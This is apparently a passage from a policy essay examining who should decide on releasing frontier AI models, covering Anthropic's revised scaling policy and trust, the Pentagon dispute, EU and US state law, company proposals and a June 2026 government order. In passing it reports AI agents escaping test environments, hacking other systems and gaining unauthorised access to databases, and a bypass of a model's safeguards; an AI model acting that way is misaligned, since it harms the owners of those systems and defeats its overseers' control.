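Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a central pledge to hold back dangerous models until safeguards were in place. Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In the current text, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic dropped the pledge because it expected a situation in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

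Three narrower promises in an appendix depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
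| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

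Anthropic's first promise to delay lapses if a competitor catches up, and its second lapses if even one competitor is careless. The promises are therefore weakest in a close race with a reckless rival, when the temptation to release early is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that leaves the choice with the company. The clauses are no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models.

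Other developers have similar clauses about rivals' safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision on deployment to the company's leadership. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI publicly announces the change, judges that the change adds little to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopt them. OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because the company must announce when it uses it.

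California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But Anthropic says it handles the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies mainly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to address the worry that its managers will put profit first. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of theirs. The Trust's power has no end date, but changes to Anthropic's governing documents can alter it.

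If the chief executive repeatedly released models that the Trust's trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could elect directors who would replace him. But they have no vote on an ordinary release and hear about it only after the decision. The board must consult them before it rewrites the safety policy, but it doesn't need their approval.

The trustees don't answer to the public either. Anthropic said in its 2023 description of the Trust that trustees would choose their own successors. People who own no shares in a company may well judge its risks more fairly than shareholders. But a patient whose hospital runs vulnerable software can't vote the trustees out, and a legislature can't remove them as it might remove the head of an agency.

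### What one company's restraint can achieve

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted this.

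Only the pause on general release is a release rule. Anthropic alone imposed it and can end it, because the company will judge when the filters are good enough.

Amodei points out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic gave up a large part of any lead it had when it delayed training for six weeks. This suggests that companies will sometimes give up an advantage voluntarily. But the delay may have changed little outside Anthropic. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled it as postponing dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

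Rivals had shown the same lack of coordination in August, with the roles reversed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

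Amodei replies that a company can influence rivals it cannot command, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

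This is plausible for practices that engineers like and that are cheap to copy, such as publishing a safety report. It is less plausible for a long delay, which is expensive to copy. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He does not rely on example alone, and also wants legislation to set the pace for all frontier developers.

### Ownership and the freedom not to sell

Defenders of company control can answer complaints about Glasswing by pointing to the same liberty that Larch's managers have. Shops, publishers and inventors often decline to sell things, and people don't accuse them of ruling over the customers they turn away.

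This is right about withholding, with some exceptions. The law has long required railways and telephone companies to serve everyone on reasonable terms, partly because their customers had no alternative. Mythos had no equal in April, but Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A lead that short is a weak reason to force the company to sell. But Anthropic's choice of partners still affected who could repair their software before attackers got comparable tools.

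Ownership gives a developer a good claim to refuse a release that others want, but no claim to go ahead with one that would expose strangers to serious harm, since nobody's property rights include a right to endanger other people. Similarly, a man who owns a dangerous dog may keep it indoors, and nobody else can insist that he let it out. If he does let it out and it bites a neighbour, his ownership of the dog does not excuse him.

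The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson would question even the comparison with an ordinary shop. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. She calls a government private when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Her main example is the workplace, where American employers can dismiss most workers for nearly any reason, including what they do in their free time.

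Anderson's idea fits the developer's own engineers well, and it also fits some customers. Anyone who uses a Mythos model must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and the company can cut off users who break its terms. The idea does not fit a bank that never got access to Mythos, because Anthropic gave the bank no orders. The bank is closer to the dependence that Philip Pettit describes, in which one party's safety rests on another's goodwill.

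Anderson answers the usual objection, that workers can leave, by pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Changing AI suppliers is far easier than emigrating, at least while rivals offer models of similar quality. But switching is harder for a hospital that has built its records system around one company's model, and the harder it is to switch, the more that company's terms resemble government.

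In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026), the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a related complaint about countries depending on a few providers who "decide when to provide or revoke access". He proposes that governments and businesses should hold the models they rely on, decide when to update them, and be able to keep running them if the supplier shuts down its service.

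Cohere sells models on those terms, so Gomez has an interest in the conclusion. He was also responding to an event that wasn't a company's free choice, since a US government order had taken Anthropic's models offline that June. His complaint still holds, because customers who lose access suffer whether the company or the government made the decision. But under his remedy, a supplier that has handed over a model can no longer withdraw it or force an update after someone discovers a danger. That may be acceptable for a model that drafts letters in Portuguese, but much less so for one that finds flaws in operating systems.

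### Knowledge, speed and answering for mistakes

A developer usually knows its own model best, which makes it a valuable adviser. But as Raz's critics point out, knowing more than other people does not entitle anyone to command them. The company can also easily share some of this knowledge by giving outside testers the model and its own results.

Release decisions depend partly on facts about the world outside the model. By June, Anthropic had concluded that the difficulty in cybersecurity had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The right date for releasing a model like Mythos therefore depends on how fast maintainers can repair their software, which they can judge better than Anthropic can.

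A company can act faster than an outside authority, which is a good reason to let it act first in an emergency and have others review the decision afterwards. Speed is a weaker reason to give the company the final decision on a planned launch, which it has usually been preparing for months. A company that can act quickly can also release a model, or relax its own safety policy, before anyone outside can object.

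Customers can get some mistakes corrected quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of the Mythos class for the general public, and quietly downgraded certain requests. Fortune (2026) reported within days that the company was changing course after criticism. But customers mostly notice problems with what they buy. A release that helps a thief break into a clinic harms people who may never have used the model, and the model's customers may still be satisfied.

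Those people can sue, but usually only after they have been harmed. A clinic would have to show which model the thief had used, that the model had made a difference, and that its developer had been careless. If one release led to thousands of attacks, the damages might exceed the company's assets. The prospect of such lawsuits makes developers more careful, as Zephyr Teachout argues, but it does not let the clinic prevent the release.

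### Setting terms for the state

A company's control over its model can also bring the company into conflict with an elected government. Anthropic's contracts with the US military prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

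The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument that politicians should decide how the armed forces use a weapon, because voters can remove them. If Amodei's company could decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, it would be making policy for a country that did not elect him and cannot remove him.

Anthropic, however, had only refused to sell on certain terms, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Axios' *Scoop* reports that OpenAI and Google both agreed to "all lawful purposes" in classified settings, although each claims that its agreement respects the same two limits. If no rival had offered a comparable model, the refusal would have given Anthropic much more power over the military. Anthropic came close to that position with Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using while the Pentagon fought the company in court.

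The courts have so far split. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department, as a customer, shared Gomez's worry about dependence on a supplier.

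On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which is about whether the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Neither court has ordered Anthropic to supply a model without its two restrictions.

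## Legislatures and agencies making release rules

A legislature can make a release rule that binds a company whether or not the company agrees, and can leave the details to an agency. The United States has no federal statute of this kind for frontier models, so the procedure is easiest to explain with a hypothetical one.

### From statute to rule

Suppose Congress passes a Model Release Act. It directs an agency to set tests for models that can find software flaws, and to delay for up to 90 days the release of any model that fails them.

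The agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide their use. The invented Act does this by naming the danger and capping the delay. The grant of power provides authorisation, because both Larch's managers and the nurses in the hospitals that its model might endanger could vote for the legislators. (The Senate, where Wyoming has as many votes as California, strains the idea of an equal say.)

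Next, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let anyone comment on it in writing. If it proposes 60 days of testing, Larch can argue that ten are enough, and a hospital can send records of how long it takes to install a repair. The agency must consider the important comments, but it doesn't count them like votes. The comments make the agency more competent because it learns things it didn't know. Commenting also gives a hearing to people who have no vote, such as the managers of a clinic in Nairobi.

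The agency must then give a serious explanation for its final rule. The Reagan administration, for example, scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it expected carmakers to install belts that drivers could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the decision because officials hadn't explained why they didn't simply require airbags.

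Larch can challenge the rule in court. A judge can set it aside if the agency exceeded the statute, skipped a required step or reasoned arbitrarily. The people the rule protects can also sue, but they have to show a concrete injury, which is harder for a patient who fears an attack that may never come than for a company that has lost 90 days of sales. Courts therefore tend to catch excessive rules more reliably than weak ones.

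Finally, elected politicians can get rid of the rule. Congress can amend the Act, or cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both chambers if the president signs the resolution. The agency can also repeal its own rule, but the airbag case established that it must give reasons.

### Old statutes and new models

Unless Congress passes a law on model releases, an agency that wanted to control them would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for something else. Recent Supreme Court decisions make that difficult.

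Under the 1984 decision *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" testing periods. A court then checks that the agency stayed within that discretion and reasoned properly.

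The major questions doctrine is a separate limit on agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal.

Suppose the Federal Trade Commission claimed that its long-standing power over "unfair" business practices lets it license frontier models. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether an early release can be "unfair". Under the major questions doctrine, the commission would also have to show that Congress clearly meant it to license one of the largest industries in the country, which it could hardly do. It could still sue a developer that lied to customers about its safety tests, because that is ordinary deception.

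These limits protect the public's right to decide, through representatives it can vote out, whether the government should have a major new power. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, replied that Congress often delegates in broad terms because it can't foresee every problem. Her point applies well to AI, since nobody drafting a statute in 2015 would have mentioned models that find flaws in operating systems.

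When Congress doesn't act, the limits may leave officials with no suitable power, so they use an unsuitable one. According to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, Smith, Microsoft's president, saw the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic this way. He thought the government was right to respond to an urgent cybersecurity risk but had only an export-control tool to use. He called the overall result "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

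### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, which the elected European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its main powers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026), are to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

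The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to take certain precautions, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, so that the provider can't withdraw a promise it made voluntarily. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

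The Act doesn't create a licence, so a provider can release a model without asking the Commission first. A later recall would work for a hosted model but not for published weights.

The Commission may soon have to establish how far its powers reach before a release. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the exemption covers these incidents. Their argument is weaker where an agent has broken into a stranger's computer, because the stranger didn't agree to take part in the research.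 But if these lawyers are right, Europe's strongest powers begin only at release, and Helen Toner's objection that release is too late would apply to them.

Europeans have some indirect control over the Commission. Voters don't elect the commissioners. Parliament must approve them and can dismiss them as a group, but only by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast.

### What American states require

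American states have moved faster than Congress but taken less power. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the 2025 law as a pared-down successor. The legislature removed the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible. It also removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general make rules. Instead, a state department recommends changes to the legislature.

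SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can ask a court to penalize a developer that fails to publish or report as required. But the attorney general would have no power to stop Larch from releasing a model the same afternoon it published a report that described a serious danger and explained why its own framework allowed the release.

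New York came closer to giving the state such a power. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition. The software trade association BSA (2026) wrote that the amendments were meant to align the law more closely with California's.

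Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Amodei groups with the other two as transparency legislation. None of the three state laws lets an official block a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* indirectly confirms this by proposing a power to block or deter dangerous deployments that goes "beyond what exists in current law".

California chose disclosure deliberately. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify". The most thorough examination of how this is working is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53's first year whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. *Trust but Verify* says lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence.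 Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims.

Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say more should follow. During the year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They recommend that California build up the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two recommendations are about verifying companies' claims, which the state must otherwise take mostly on trust, however much the companies publish.

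Other reviewers are harsher. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles for governing AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should forbid developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and should let agencies set and enforce standards. It also warns that a federal version of the California law could become outdated, because California relies on its legislature to update the definitions, and Congress passes far fewer bills than the hundreds that legislature passes each year.

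### States against Washington

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. This is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump couldn't abolish those laws by himself, so in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

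BSA makes a reasonable case for pre-emption. It notes that laws such as SB 53 deal with weapons of mass destruction and other matters of national security, which the federal government often handles best. It wants Congress to override only state laws on the same topic as the new federal law. Another argument for pre-emption is democratic, since a developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas, and Californian legislators therefore partly set the rules for Texans, who can't vote them out.

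But Texans are represented in Congress, which can replace California's rule with a national one if its members can agree on one. If Congress overrode the state laws without making its own rule, the decision would pass from legislators in Sacramento to the developers, and Texans would gain no say. Pre-emption is therefore much easier to defend when it comes with a federal rule.

Several bills in Congress would create a federal framework for AI. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), by a policy manager at a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, follows the negotiations over two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least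 $1 million a day. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

### What the companies ask for

Most large American AI developers now say they want binding federal rules, but they disagree about whether an official should be able to stop a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these developers. Google proposes an industry-funded body to which developers would certify their own models. The other four address the government's role more directly.

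Anthropic goes furthest on paper. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aeroplanes, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high standards of safety. Anthropic (2026) sets out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would examine each developer's risk reports. An agency could act in four situations:

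- the developer hasn't completed or published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found that the models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

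This is a weaker power than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. Under Anthropic's scheme, the agency would mostly respond to models a developer had already deployed, and the usual sanction would apply to the developer's next model. Anthropic also presents these powers as options, and suggests policymakers could start with something lighter. One of its optional safeguards against abuse would require the government to accept that a model was safe if both the developer and a properly qualified evaluator thought so, even if the government's own scientists disagreed.

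The other safeguards are valuable. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike and could not favour or punish a company for unrelated reasons. It might also have to ask a court to impose any penalty. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse if a court didn't uphold it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models be required to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend precautions, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. But OpenAI states that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". This contradicts Pielemeier and colleagues' claim that OpenAI hasn't addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt releases.

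If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline prevents an understaffed agency from blocking a model through delay alone. But if Congress cut CAISI's budget, it would be letting models out untested without voting to do so. In a line-by-line markup of the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the most important requirements depend on testing methods that don't yet exist.

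By September OpenAI was calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory requirements, but he did not propose giving CAISI a veto.

Microsoft took the strongest position of the four, but that was three years ago. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, told a Senate subcommittee that the risks of highly capable models were too important to address "through self-regulation alone". He supported a licensing regime under an independent body, with testing before deployment, and separate licences for the data centres that run the models. In his July 2026 interview, Smith still said frontier models need assessment before release, but he doesn't mention licences in the remarks that Nolan reports.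 He asked for a government that isn't "heavy-handed" but has enough power to do what is necessary.

Meta opposes a fixed review. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg argues that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. He would give the government partly trained versions of new models, and engineers to help repair critical systems, so that officials could prepare while training continues. This would give them more warning than a test just before launch, though a partly trained model may lack abilities the finished one has. Zuckerberg accepts that a longer delay may sometimes be right if American companies have a comfortable lead.

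Mark Zuckerberg says that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. Meta's independent directors will approve its criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

| Company | Check it proposes | Could an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Independent evaluation, with an agency reviewing the results | Yes, under some of its options |
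| OpenAI (2026) | Compulsory CAISI evaluation before public release | No |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licence for developers of highly capable models | Yes, by refusing the licence |
| Meta (2026) | Early government access to partly trained models | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the common features of the state laws into a federal framework and then pre-empt state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless the federal law matches or exceeds Anthropic's own proposal, and says obeying a federal rule should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

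### Expertise and speed

Critics of public regulation say that officials don't know enough about frontier models to regulate them well. Amodei takes this criticism seriously and cites an argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules end up ineffective and burdensome.

Legislators don't need to design the tests themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* suggests that Congress set lasting principles and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop the methods. A law can also require companies to share what they know. OpenAI points out that the government has classified intelligence and its own experts on biological and chemical weapons, so officials know some things that companies don't.

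Legislatures, agencies and developers all lack good tests of how dangerous a model is, so the lack of tests doesn't justify preferring the developer's judgement. Because early tests may need correcting, and a test written into a statute can be corrected only by another statute, there is good reason to leave particular tests out of the statute.

Agencies need people who can run the tests. OpenAI proposes special hiring rules so that CAISI can recruit quickly and pay competitive salaries. Without something like this, any agency that Congress creates will lack those people, whatever powers it has.

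Delay is a more serious problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add most of those rules during negotiations.

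Amodei observes that legislation is often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. Much of the delay happens only once, because after Congress creates a power, an agency can use it in days, as safety regulators do when they ground an aircraft. States can also legislate quickly. California's legislature introduced and passed SB 53 in less than nine months in 2025, although a disclosure law like SB 53 is easier to agree on than a power to block releases.

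### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulator so strongly that the regulator repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors.

American air travel fits his theory well. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and approved none.

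Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of Boeing's own 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later criticised the FAA for delegating too much. An AI agency that relied on developers' own staff to interpret test results would run the same risk.

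Even open procedures can favour industry. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied comments on dozens of routine federal rules. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies were more likely to change a rule in the direction businesses wanted. This weakens the claim that public comment lets everyone be heard, because large developers employ people to watch for proposals that a hospital may not know exist.

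For AI, the greater danger at present may be weak rules or none. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts. Most worried mainly that industry influence would prevent regulation, weaken it or skew its priorities, and 15 discussed how companies shape the agenda. The interviews suggest what informed observers fear, but they don't measure how often capture happens.

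People also move between the field's few employers. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report is biased, and the state office needs people who understand the subject. But officials who hope to work for a developer have a reason to avoid offending it.

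The risk of capture is a reason to design agencies carefully, but a poor reason to leave decisions to companies, since a company that regulates itself already serves its own interests. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning evaluators to developers at random and paying the evaluators from a common fund, so that developers can't choose lenient ones. Voters can also eventually act against a captured agency through their legislators. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, over the objections of most of the large ones, and the Civil Aeronautics Board later closed.

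### Uninformed voters and people abroad

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions, and that giving ignorant voters power over others violates that right. Few voters could explain what model weights are, so on this view an elected legislature has no special right to set release rules.

Voters leave release decisions to elected representatives, who can appoint experts and dismiss them if things go badly. Voters also know some things better than any engineer, such as how much risk to their own hospital they would accept in exchange for better software. Christiano would give everyone an equal say in that choice.

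A different complaint is that legislatures don't listen to voters. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites surveys in which more than 80% of Americans said elected officials don't care what people like them think, and seven in ten said ordinary people have too little influence over Congress. The surveys measure perceived legitimacy, and people could be wrong about their representatives, but an AI statute that Congress passed after hearing mainly from developers would confirm their suspicion.

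People abroad have a stronger complaint, because American rules affect them and they can't vote in American elections. When the US government's June order took Anthropic's models offline, a British legislator said that hospitals and researchers had lost access to crucial technology overnight, as Nolan reports. A permissive American law could also harm people abroad, by allowing a company to release a dangerous model.

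Existing procedures give foreigners a little influence over release rules. They can comment on proposed American rules. World Trade Organization members must also notify one another of many draft technical regulations that could affect trade and take comments into account, although a release rule made for national security might be exempt. Other governments can pass their own laws, as the EU has done, and an American company that wants European customers must obey the EU's. None of this protects a small country much from published weights, which people can download anywhere. But foreigners have even less influence when a company decides alone, because they can't comment on a draft of its decision or ask their government to negotiate over it.

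### Rules that the regulated ask for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and OpenAI now supports similar laws in other states. If companies help write the rules that bind them, those rules may look little different from voluntary commitments.

A company can rewrite its own safety policy if it changes its mind, but it can't cancel a law it asked for. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but if it came to regret supporting SB 53, it would have to persuade California's legislature to repeal the law.

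The requests may still be self-interested. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic's proposals can't be entirely separated from its commercial interests, because the company needs to show investors that it leads on safety and to strengthen its market position.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a common pattern in which groups with moral and financial motives support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they made money when the legal shops closed. The bootleggers' motives didn't make the Baptists' reasons any worse. A legislature should therefore judge a proposal by its effects and by what people other than its proposer say about it, and look especially hard at the parts that benefit the proposer.

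The thresholds in Anthropic's framework are reassuring because they exempt start-ups and cover Anthropic itself. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests than the bill required. The framework's rules on limiting access to models already in use deserve more suspicion. Anthropic could comply easily because it keeps its best models on servers it controls, but a rival that publishes its models' weights could not, and might have to stop publishing them. There may be a good safety reason for these rules, but Anthropic shouldn't be the one to judge it.

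A law that a company requested is no less legitimate for that if legislators also heard the company's rivals, its critics and the people at risk, and could have refused. The greater threat is a legislature that passes only what the largest companies will accept. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it, though he gave reasons other than their opposition. A year later he signed a law that left out the earlier bill's most controversial provisions. Two bills can't prove that the industry has a veto, and the later law may be the better one. But if every binding release rule needed the major developers' agreement, their consent would determine the content of the law.

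## Government orders issued without a public process

No federal statute expressly lets an official block the release of a frontier model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless forced two models off the market with a letter to one company. The department had published no rule beforehand and gave no reasons in the letter. In April and late June, officials also influenced releases without issuing an order.

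### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards against misuse, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

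Early on Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either version. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

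The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone that evening.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the problem was. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. After two weeks of tests, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had reproduced the results.

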